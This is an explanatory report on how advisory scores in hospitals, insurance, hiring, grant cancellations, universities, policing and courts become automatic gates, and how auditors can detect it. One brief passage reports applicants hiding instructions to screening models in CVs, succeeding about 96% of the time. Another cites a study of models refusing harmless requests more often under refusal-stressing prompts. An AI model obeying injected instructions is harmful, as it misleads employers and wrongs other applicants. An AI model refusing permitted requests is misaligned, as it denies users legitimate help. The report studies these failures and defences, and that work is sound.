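Staff who receive too many unhelpful alerts start to dismiss even the important ones. This *alert fatigue* is nearly the opposite of automation bias. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites override rates above 90% for drug alerts.

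The 2026 study of interruptive alerts also cites a large health system where 53,106 pop-ups a month took up about 71 hours of staff time. That is roughly five seconds per pop-up, which is rarely long enough to reconsider a prescription.

Careful staff can still have a high override rate. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) notes that staff may override an alert because it is a duplicate, a known exception or a poor alert. If 12% of sepsis alerts are right, staff could dismiss the other 88% without making a mistake. To tell whether overrides are mistakes, a hospital has to look at which alerts staff dismiss and what happens to those patients.

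Hospitals can make alerts harder to ignore by requiring staff to do something before they continue. Penn Medicine describes a trial of a "nearly hard stop" for doctors who tried to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong. Doctors dropped the second drug after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% under standard practice. But an ethics board stopped the trial after six months because the alert had also deterred doctors from prescriptions that were right, and four patients had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. None came to harm.

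A sepsis protocol can have a similar effect by attaching orders to an alert. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case in Henderson, Nevada, where a hospital's computer flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for sepsis. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, an emergency nurse, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter, which meant that her kidneys were failing and a large dose of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway, and he refused. A doctor overheard them and ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure instead.

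The Nevadan's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) describes the doctor's treatment differently, but in both versions the patient avoided the rapid fluids only because a doctor stepped in. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI supports its care teams' judgement and does not replace it. The order came from the hospital's protocol after the software raised a flag.

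Staff and managers may disagree about whether a step is compulsory. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia and was sure it was wrong. According to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review, she believed she needed a doctor's approval to override it and could face discipline if she was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood, despite the risk of infection, and the test was negative. The medical center said the protocol was recommended but not required, and that nurses who disagreed should use their judgement and contact the doctor. Mortgage lenders had similarly treated a credit score of 620 as a minimum while Fannie Mae was telling them it was not.

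Becker's also reports a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, a union. About a quarter said AI had prompted them to make choices they thought were against patients' interests. Of those, 17% said they could override the AI, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns against some uses of AI in hospitals, so these figures are better evidence that limits on overriding AI exist than of how common they are.

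Other hospitals require an assessment instead of a treatment. An intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, but that policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one. These assessments take time and can keep nurses from sicker patients. They are still much safer than compulsory fluids, because the nurse can look at the patient and decide to do nothing.

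Hospitals should therefore consider what order is attached to an alert when they set the cut-off. At Michigan in 2018 and 2019, 12% of alerts were right. At that rate, a hospital that gave fluids after every alert would treat about seven patients without sepsis for each one who had it. Many would be unharmed, but some would have failing hearts or kidneys, and the fluids could harm them. This can happen even with decision-support software that the US Food and Drug Administration does not regulate, because the hospital can add the order itself.

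### A birth calculator that limited women's choices

A woman who has had a caesarean can often choose between planning another and trying to give birth vaginally. Most who try succeed, but a failed attempt ends in an unplanned caesarean, which carries more risk than a planned one. In 2007 Grobman and colleagues published a calculator to help women and their doctors discuss this choice. It estimated the chance of a vaginal birth from a woman's age, body mass index, race or ethnicity, previous births and the reason for the earlier caesarean.

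The calculator was meant to aid counselling, but researchers and midwives later described hospitals and practices that used it to decide who could try a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Some would not support an attempt if the estimated chance of success was below a cut-off such as 60%. A woman with an estimate of 59% was still more likely than not to succeed. The calculator also had no information about what she wanted. She might accept a greater risk of an unplanned operation because she wanted several more children, and each caesarean makes the next pregnancy more dangerous.

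The cut-off also made the calculator's treatment of race more harmful. Being Black or Hispanic roughly halved a woman's estimated odds of success. For a 30-year-old woman with a body mass index of 26, one caesarean because the baby was breech, and no vaginal births, the 2007 formula gives a 74% chance if she is white and 59% if she is Black or Hispanic. A doctor counselling her could explain that the difference reflects past patients and may have social causes. With a cut-off of 60%, she can attempt a vaginal birth only if she is white.

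Vyas and colleagues criticised the calculator's use of race in 2019, and in 2021 Grobman and colleagues published a version without race or ethnicity that performed about as well as the original. Also in 2021, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advised that a calculator's result should not be a barrier to attempting a vaginal birth. This advice was at least as important as the new formula, because a hospital can apply a cut-off of 60% to either version.

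Such a cut-off also prevents a hospital from finding out whether the cut-off is wrong. If no woman who scores below 60% can attempt a vaginal birth, the hospital will never see how many would have succeeded. Its records for these women will show only successful planned caesareans, which could make the policy look safe.

### Predicted length of stay and insurance denials

Unlike most hospital wards, insurers have a financial reason to act on a score. Many older Americans get their Medicare benefits through private Medicare Advantage plans. After a serious illness or injury, a plan may pay for care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre, and it saves money if the patient leaves sooner.

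NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, developed nH Predict to estimate how long such patients will need care. The software compares a patient with records of millions of earlier ones to predict the length of stay and likely discharge date. A care team could use the prediction to arrange equipment at home or give the family advance notice. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is meant for this kind of planning and is not used to make coverage decisions. The company says it bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

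In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The families allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors' judgement and cut off payment for care that patients' doctors considered necessary. Lokken's family says it had to pay roughly $150,000 for his care over the following year.

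The complaint also alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of over 90%, but it bases this on the share of appeals that patients won, which can't establish the error rate for all denials because, according to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, this would mean 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals, with no independent decision on the other 99,800. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest could be much lower. But many patients were too ill to appeal or did not know how, so the small number of appeals is not evidence that the other denials were right.

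Whether the prediction was advice or an automatic decision depends on how UnitedHealth's staff used it. STAT, a health news site, reported in 2023 that naviHealth managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. For a single patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. An employee with that target could formally decide each case but would have almost no room to disagree with the prediction.

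In 2024 a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. These figures come from the insurer's records, so they are stronger evidence than the complaint. They do not show how much of the rise nH Predict caused, because UnitedHealthcare changed other parts of its review process in the same period.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth, largely because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the contract claim depends on whether they did. The judge ruled only on whether the claims could proceed and did not decide whether nH Predict had denied anyone's care.

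### Limits on denials by algorithm

Medicare's rules restrict how private plans can use predictions. Since 2024, plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other suitable health professional must also review any denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it.

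In guidance from February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services applied these rules to algorithms. Plans can use software to help with coverage decisions, but a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment for care after a hospital stay. The plan must first reassess the patient's condition. An insurer could still use nH Predict to decide when to do that reassessment.

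Several states have limited how the health plans they regulate can deny care. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and any AI tool involved must consider the patient's own clinical history. Later that year, Texas went further and banned automated systems from making such denials, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial personally and use independent judgement. These laws offer little help to people in Medicare Advantage, because federal rules mostly take precedence there.

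An insurer can formally comply with a rule against denials by algorithm alone by having doctors sign off on them with little review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had signed off on more than 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's process used simple matching of diagnoses and tests rather than AI, and the company disputed ProPublica's account of it. A doctor cannot read a patient's notes in 1.2 seconds, so a regulator that wants individual review needs to ask how long reviewers spend on each case and which records they open.

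### Why refusals need stronger evidence

When a score only alerts staff, doctors can still treat the patients it misses. In the Houston emergency departments, doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics for 3,180 patients with sepsis who never triggered an alert. When an insurer stops paying for a nursing home, the patient's doctor can still recommend care, but the family may have to pay thousands of dollars to continue it.

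False alarms are also easier to notice than wrongly ended care. A nurse who answers a false alarm usually finds out within minutes, and if there are too many, the ward complains. Such complaints led Michigan to pause its alerts. An insurer that wrongly ends a patient's care may see only that the stay ended on the predicted date, which makes the prediction look accurate. To find its mistakes, the insurer would have to follow patients after they leave, or keep paying for a random sample of those it would have refused.

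## How do today's AI products become automatic gates?

Credit scores and sepsis scores come from models that specialists built for one task. Many newer products get their scores from a general-purpose language model, so a customer can create a new score by typing a question. Recruitment software is a common example. More than 30 employers described their automated hiring to the UK regulator, the ICO, for *Recruitment rewired*. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, these employers tended to automate early steps, such as scoring and ranking CVs before anyone had spoken to the candidates.

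### Ten copies of the same CV

In January and February 2026, Privacy International opened employer accounts on free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The group's *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) reports the results, and its *Technical Annex* (2026) describes the method. The group posted ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members each wrote a plain CV, and the group submitted each CV as ten separate candidates, one per listing. Every candidate for the same role should have received the same score.

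| What the group submitted | Platform | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal officer's own CV | Talenteria | 5.5 out of 10 | 7.23 out of 10 |
| Technologist's own CV | Talenteria | 1.9 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 |
| Technologist's CV, written by ChatGPT | Manatal | 55% | 78% |
| Scripted answers in the legal officer's AI video interview | Talenteria | 4.9 out of 10 | 6.0 out of 10 |

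Manatal was steadier with the technologist's own CV, which scored 28% in eight of ten attempts.

Talenteria also let employers set automatic actions based on the scores. In a second round, the group set the platform to reject candidates below 6, send those from 6 to 9 to interview and put those above 9 forward for an offer. Two of the ten legal officer candidates scored below 6, while others with the same CV went through to interview. A real applicant gets only one score, so someone with this CV might have had a one-in-five chance of rejection through bad luck.

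The filter itself also malfunctioned. It left the two low-scoring legal officers unsorted, along with a third who scored 7. All the technologists scored below 6, but it rejected only two of them. Those two scored 2.83, the same as others it did not reject.

Another filter, the "knockout question", could disqualify a candidate for an unsatisfactory written answer. The expected answer to one question, about which coding languages the candidate knew, was Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript. The candidate listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL, and mentioned AI coding tools. The platform gave the answer one star out of four and marked it "No match", though a technical recruiter would probably have wanted to talk to the candidate.

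Both platforms preferred CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job listing, even when these contained blanks such as a placeholder for the candidate's degree. Talenteria (2026) replied that a CV tailored to a job description may seem a better fit because it contains more matching terms. That is probably why, but it means the score partly measured how closely a candidate had copied the advertisement.

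Talenteria described its product as a support tool that employers should not use as the sole basis for rejecting anyone, but its screening rules let employers use it that way. When Privacy International tested the product, recruiters could move a candidate to another folder but could not correct the score. Talenteria has since added that option, and says it has also updated its models and scoring. Manatal did not respond. The test covered only two people's CVs on trial accounts, and Privacy International could not tell whether a rejected candidate would have received an automatic email. The test is therefore better evidence of what the product allowed than of what employers do with it.

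Some vendors reuse scores, so an applicant rejected by one employer may be judged on the same results by another. Pymetrics, which assesses applicants with computer games, keeps their results for up to 330 days, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers found that 4% of people who applied for ten jobs through Pymetrics were turned down for all ten, more than the researchers would expect if each employer had decided independently. The plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit over another vendor's screening software, makes a similar complaint.

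### What language models change

A conventional scoring model returns the same number whenever it receives the same data, but a language model can give different answers because it writes piece by piece and usually picks each piece partly at random. Developers control the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated the same gradings with two small models and found that lowering the temperature to zero cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other.

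Some newer models vary even at temperature zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the share of items whose verdicts changed ranged from 0.13% for one Claude model to between 5% and 10% for another. The share was about 40% on close calls, which matter most for a gate because they are near the cut-off.

An employer could score each CV three times and go with the majority. If a single run wrongly rejects a candidate one time in five, and the runs are independent, the majority does so about one time in ten. But repetition can't correct an error that every run shares. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studied models that mark essays and found that most gave consistent marks, but that each was too harsh or too lenient in its own way. Averaging more marks from a harsh model gives a steadier result, but one that is still too low.

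A language model's score out of 100 is rarely a probability, and its meaning differs between models. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four models assess 210 CVs for 14 jobs, sometimes by giving a score and sometimes by answering "shortlist" or "reject". The cut-off that best reproduced each model's own shortlist was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An employer that interviews everyone above 60 and switches from MiniMax to DeepSeek would start to interview many people whom DeepSeek would reject if asked directly.

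The same problem can arise between versions of a model from the same developer. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored CVs higher than its successor, GPT-5.2, did. The three models in that comparison gave differing final results for 39% of CVs.

Asking a model for its confidence may not identify the doubtful cases. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) describes research at Reddit in which a model's confidence in its final answer stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 even when its verdict reversed. A rule that sent answers with confidence below 0.95 to a person for review would have sent almost none of these cases.

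A deployer also can't rely on a model to adjust correctly for the base rate. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) told models how common AI texts were and asked them whether a human or an AI had written various German texts. Most models trained to be assistants shifted their answers by more than the stated rate justified, while the versions from before that training shifted by less.

The wording of a prompt can act as a hidden threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same harmful and harmless requests under differently worded standing instructions. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge tells two kinds of case apart (d′) from how readily the judge says yes (the criterion, c). If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F is the share of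 harmless ones that it refuses, and z converts a share into its position on a standard bell curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A lower c means the model refuses more readily. The average c was 0.302 with instructions that stressed refusing and 0.553 with instructions that stressed answering. All 13 models moved in this direction, while d′ changed much less. At a d′ of 2.35, roughly the middle of the reported averages, switching from the answering instructions to the refusing ones raises refusals of harmful requests from 73% to 81%, and of harmless ones from 4.2% to 7.0%. An engineer could get much the same result by lowering a numerical cut-off. More specific instructions also made models refuse more, without reliably making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

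The study concerns refusals rather than benefit claims, and it tested the three most advanced models on only about 30 requests each. Still, a manager at the benefits agency who changes "flag claims that are fraudulent" to "flag claims that could be fraudulent" probably lowers the cut-off, and a log of threshold changes would not record the edit.

The wording of a case can also change the result. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on medical, financial, career and legal questions, stating the same probability as either a chance of gain or a chance of loss. The type of recommendation changed in 32.4% of the comparisons, although it rarely went from a plain yes to a plain no. When models compare two answers, the order can matter. In one set of tests in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), swapping the order changed the verdict in 2% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro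 and 38% for the older GPT-4o-mini.

Developers often make a model answer with a single word or number so that software can read it. Someone would have to interpret a paragraph about a candidate, but a program can act on "reject" by itself. A forced answer also discards information. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, the average score MiniMax gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but MiniMax still answered "shortlist" every time. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked to rank equally qualified candidates did not reliably decline to choose.

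In a more extreme example, Laubrock's pilot tests had four commercial models judge short chat messages. None identified more than 16% of the AI-written ones as AI, whichever prompt he used, even though GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written those messages themselves. But Claude Opus's confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. Its yes/no answers put the cut-off in the wrong place and hid most of the information a reader could have got from the ratings.

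Applicants can also write instructions to a language model, which they could never do with a credit score. Roy and colleagues hid orders to the screening software in CVs. A recruiter who noticed such an order would ignore it. Clearly separating the CV from the employer's instructions, and stating who may change the rules, could reduce the orders' success rate from about 96% to below 6%.

### A chatbot's yes or no

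A US court opinion, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), describes how government staff used a chatbot's one-line answers to help choose which grants to cancel. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) pays for research, museums and archives. In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff rated each recent grant's connection to DEI and related subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new unit for cutting federal spending, then took over the review.

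One of them, Justin Fox, turned to the grants that NEH staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No" and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he and his colleague did not read the grant applications.

The words "at all" set a very low threshold, because almost any project about people has some connection to diversity. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes, and for a plan to digitise old books with movable flaps. DOGE also cancelled $349,000 for a museum's air conditioning after ChatGPT flagged it (Rogelberg, 2026, *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*).

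Fox copied the answers into the final lists beside the staff ratings. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, did not know that the answers came from ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare any grant whose listed reason showed no link to DEI, but the two employees refused. In April 2025 DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, and sent the letters under McDonald's name.

OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, with a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. OpenAI's usage policies also restrict high-stakes automated decisions. Nobody at DOGE seems to have checked ChatGPT's answers against the applications.

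Fox used keyword searches and the staff ratings as well as ChatGPT, so ChatGPT alone did not determine which grants were cancelled. Because the lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40, a "no" from ChatGPT offered little protection. A "yes" mattered more because it gave officials a reason to cancel a grant that NEH's own staff had considered irrelevant to the President's orders. ChatGPT's output served partly to justify what two officials already wanted to do.

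The government argued in court that any discrimination in the sorting came from ChatGPT. Judge McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", as quoted in PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. In May 2026 she ruled the cancellations unlawful and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. The NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

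*Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) reports that the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, introduced software in December 2025 that checks applications for at least 235 terms. A lawsuit alleges that the list came from words that appeared often in grants terminated earlier that year. If so, mistakes in those terminations could make similar new projects look suspect.

### Leads that become proof

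Some universities have treated a detector's score as evidence of cheating. Turnitin, best known for plagiarism checks, also estimates how much of an essay AI wrote. It warns that the estimate can be wrong and should not be the sole basis for action against a student. In October 2025 ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university, which used Turnitin's detector, called the figures substantially overstated but confirmed that it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. It stopped using the detector in March 2025.

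One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, with results missing from her transcript while she applied for jobs. People made the final decision, but the score had been enough to start an investigation, which caused much of the harm.

Even a low error rate produces many false accusations. Turnitin has said its detector's rate is below 1%. Vanderbilt University switched the detector off in 2023, noting that 1% of the 75,000 papers it had checked in a year would be 750.

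Police have made arrests in a similar way. Face-recognition software compares a picture with a database and lists the most similar faces. In 2019 Detroit detectives looking for a watch thief had the Michigan State Police run a search, which returned an old licence photo of Robert Williams. The report stated in capital letters that the match was only an investigative lead, not probable cause for an arrest. Detectives showed a line-up of six photos, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. She picked Williams. Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours, as Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

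The line-up added little independent evidence. The software had searched a large database for someone who resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing the same video with six photos was likely to choose the same face. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based only on a match or on a line-up that directly follows one. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people whom the software had picked out, without independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

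### Defaults and monthly updates

A vendor's default threshold can matter more than its advice, because customers have to change the setting to follow the advice. Amazon set the default similarity threshold in Rekognition, its face-recognition service, at 80%. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used that default to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, and got 28 false matches. Amazon objected that 80% suited everyday uses such as recognising objects, and that police should use a much higher threshold, which it later specified as 99%.

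The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then Amazon's best-known police customer, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it used no threshold, so its officers saw the closest matches however weak they were. That can be reasonable if officers treat the matches as suggestions, but it meant Amazon's recommended 99% threshold protected no one there. Amazon stopped letting police use the face-matching service in 2020, but it could have set a stricter default for police accounts years earlier.

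Talenteria told Privacy International that knockout questions are for strict requirements, such as a licence or permission to work in a country, and that customers normally receive guidance. The page where the group wrote its questions did not include this information. A recruiter would have seen a warning there while writing the questions.

An update can also make a cut-off out of date, as OpenAI warns users of its moderation scores. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, sometimes with a new model or new scoring rules, and lets some customers choose their own OpenAI model. A recruiter's cut-off of 6 could therefore become stricter or looser while a job is being filled.

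### When models set the pass mark

AI developers also use model-graded scores as gates in their own work. In 2024, Hugging Face released FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of training text. To build it, researchers had a language model rate nearly half a million web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a smaller model to imitate those ratings and ran it on the rest. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 removed about 92% of the text and left 1.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A second version with a cut-off of 2 has 5.4 trillion tokens.

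Hugging Face compared cut-offs by training models on the pages each one kept, which is more testing than many deployers do. But nobody reads the discarded pages, and the people who wrote them don't know that a model graded their work. If the grader scores a dialect or a style of writing too low, the only sign may be that later models handle it badly.

O'Herlihy and Català propose a pass mark for a model's decisions. One model decides whether a Reddit post breaks the rules, and a second checks whether the written rules support that decision. Software may enforce decisions in a community without human review if the second model finds at least 90% of them defensible and no more than 15% ambiguous. A decision is ambiguous if the rules could also support the opposite one. In tests on past posts, 78.6% of decisions came from communities that passed. The second model judged 2.72% of those decisions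 indefensible, compared with 5.66% overall. Reddit had not put the system into use when they wrote the paper.

The idea is sensible because it keeps people in charge where the rules are unclear. But the pass mark depends on another model's judgement, which is also unstable. O'Herlihy and Català took 100 cases, half of them chosen because earlier verdicts had flipped, and ran that second model 1,000 times on each. In 44 cases, between 10% and 90% of the runs labelled the decision indefensible.

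The result also depends on what the deployer puts in the prompt. For r/AskReddit, one of the site's largest communities, the second model checked the same 37,286 decisions with different amounts of rule text. When it was given only the titles of the rules, it labeled 18.2% of decisions ambiguous, so the community would have failed the test and kept its human reviewers. With a short description added to each title, the figure fell to 8.8%, and software could have taken over.

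## How can a developer or auditor tell that advice has become a gate?

A written promise of human review is weak evidence that review takes place. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research by Green, who compared 41 government policies on human oversight with studies of how people use computers. Green concluded in 2022 that people generally cannot do what the policies require. An auditor therefore has to find out what happened in actual cases. Most of the useful tests need the deployer's records, but a developer usually has only the traffic that its customers send.

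### The jump at the threshold

Suppose an auditor sorts the benefits agency's claims from last year by score. The agency refused 12% of the claims that scored just below 0.80 and 91% of those that scored just above. The difference, 79 percentage points, is the *jump at the threshold*. Claims at 0.79 and 0.81 have nearly the same risk of fraud, so caseworkers who weighed the evidence in each file would refuse them at similar rates.

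Economists call this comparison *regression discontinuity*. Small accidents, such as an extra change of address, decide which side of the cut-off a borderline claim falls on, so the two groups should be alike except for how the agency treats them. The auditor can't simply compare everything below the cut-off with everything above it. If refusals rise by 2 points for every 0.01 of score, claims from 0.80 to 0.90 will have a refusal rate 20 points higher than claims from 0.70 to 0.80, even with no jump at all. The auditor therefore fits one line to the refusals on each side, extends both to the cut-off and measures the gap between them:

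refusal rate = a + b × distance + J × above + d × (distance × above)

Distance is the score minus the cut-off, and "above" is 1 for claims at or over the cut-off and 0 for the rest. J is the jump, and d lets the two lines have different slopes.

The test needs the score and the decision for every case near the cut-off, including those the system did not flag. If the agency doesn't disclose its cut-off, an auditor can usually find it by graphing refusals against scores and looking for a sudden jump, like the one in the number of mortgages at a score of 620. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes the standard design, in which crossing the threshold determines the treatment, from a "fuzzy" one for scores that only inform a decision. A jump of 100 percentage points in the refusal rate would mean that the cut-off determined the outcome of every borderline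 case.

### Jumps in court decisions

Some of the best studies of this kind come from American courts, where judges receive scores that predict reoffending. In 2002 Virginia introduced a score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who faced jail or prison. If a defendant scored below a cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet of the judge's worksheets recommended an alternative punishment, though the judge could ignore the recommendation.

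Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below, and that their sentences were about 23% longer. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders instead raised the top of the recommended range for high scorers. Crossing its first cut-off also raised the chance of incarceration by 6 percentage points, and sentences were about 34% longer. These effects matter to defendants, but they are far smaller than a gate would produce.

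Judges followed 44% of the recommendations for an alternative punishment. The much smaller jump suggests that many of those defendants would have received one anyway, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

An auditor also can't tell from a jump which side of the cut-off changed. Virginia designed the first score to keep low-risk people out of prison, but judges apparently treated a missing recommendation as a reason to be harsher. Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after the score was introduced, with ineligible defendants as a control group, and found that overall incarceration had not changed. An auditor who saw only the jump could easily have concluded that judges had become more lenient below the cut-off. The benefits agency could have the same problem if caseworkers start approving claims at 0.79 with little scrutiny because the software didn't flag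 them.

Other things besides the advice may change at the cut-off. Judges setting bail in Kentucky already had a risk prediction for each defendant before June 2011, when a new policy recommended against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. After that, both the risk label and the recommendation changed at the line between moderate and high risk, so the jump in decisions there would combine their effects. To separate them, Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, subtracted the jump before the policy from the jump after it. For example, if decisions had differed by 10 points at the line before the policy and by 30 points after it, the policy would account for 20.

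The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which Albright estimates they had previously used in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation alone increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the defendant commits another crime. An auditor should therefore check what words appeared beside the score. Allegheny's cut-off also triggered both a label and an approval rule.

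An auditor can also use a date as the cut-off. Travis County, Texas, began scoring defendants on 14 January 2013 and scored over 75% of those newly booked from that day. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) compared people booked just before and just after the change. Release without a cash bond rose by between 4.5% and 7.5%, and detention before trial fell by between 7% and 10%. At the benefits agency, a graph of daily refusals would show when the automatic rule took effect, provided nothing else changed that week.

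The evidence on COMPAS, a commercial risk score, is less clear. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Cowgill found a "non-trivial effect" in 2018 at the points where a score moves from one risk band to the next. But the paper also identifies a processing error in the data, and leaves open whether Cowgill corrected it or whether a correction would matter. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, uses more than ten thousand court records from Broward County, Florida, to compare decisions before and after COMPAS arrived. With COMPAS, judges were much less likely to confine people rated low-risk, and much more likely to confine people rated high-risk, than they had been to confine comparable people before. This is consistent with judges responding to the score, but other changes in those years could also have affected the results.

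Decision-makers may also ignore advice. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing score introduced in 2020, and even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised it. A cut-off in an official document therefore doesn't prove that advice has become a gate.

### How the jump test can mislead

Careful review can also produce a large jump in refusals at the cut-off. If the agency's scores are well calibrated, about 81% of the claims scored 0.81 are fraudulent. If caseworkers read every file above 0.80 and hardly any below it, careful staff would refuse about 81% of claims just above the cut-off and very few just below, a jump nearly as large as the one in the example. The 91% refusal rate is more suspicious, because the agency must have refused at least 10 honest claims in every 100 just above the cut-off.

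A gate can also exist without a visible jump. If fifty caseworkers see only a raw score and each refuses every claim above a different personal cutoff, the office's refusal rate will rise smoothly with the score. The auditor should therefore repeat the test for each caseworker who has handled enough claims. Stevenson and Doleac did this for judges and found a group of courts that responded much more strongly than the rest.

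Staff may alter the inputs to get the score they want. A caseworker who thinks a claimant is honest might leave out a detail that would push the score to 0.80. Claims would then bunch just below the cut-off, and those just above and just below it would no longer be comparable. Stevenson and Doleac found no sudden change at the cut-offs in defendants' age, race, sex or recent convictions. They had more difficulty judging bunching because Virginia's scores were sums of whole numbers, many of them multiples of three.

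A more basic problem is that coarse scores can leave no cases just below the cut-off. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) gives the example of a simple model that can return only three different scores. A language model that answers "shortlist" or "reject" has no near misses either. An auditor could instead submit the same file several times, as Privacy International did with its CVs. If the model's answers vary by chance and the outcome always follows the answer, nothing in the file can explain the difference in outcomes.

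### Override rates and time per case

An override rate means little by itself, although deployers often cite it as evidence of human judgement. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 claims and gets 95% right. A perfect reviewer overrides the 50 wrong outputs, which makes every decision correct. A careless reviewer who overrides 5% of claims at random also makes about 50 overrides, but only two or three correct an error, so 90.5% of the final decisions are right, compared with 95% if the reviewer had approved everything.

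*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with known errors is not reviewing. This is a good rule over a long period, but over 20 claims even a perfect reviewer has a 36% chance of seeing no errors from this model. Over 100 claims, the chance is below 1%. The agency also needs an error rate that doesn't depend on the reviewers, which it can get by having senior staff decide a random sample of claims without seeing the scores.

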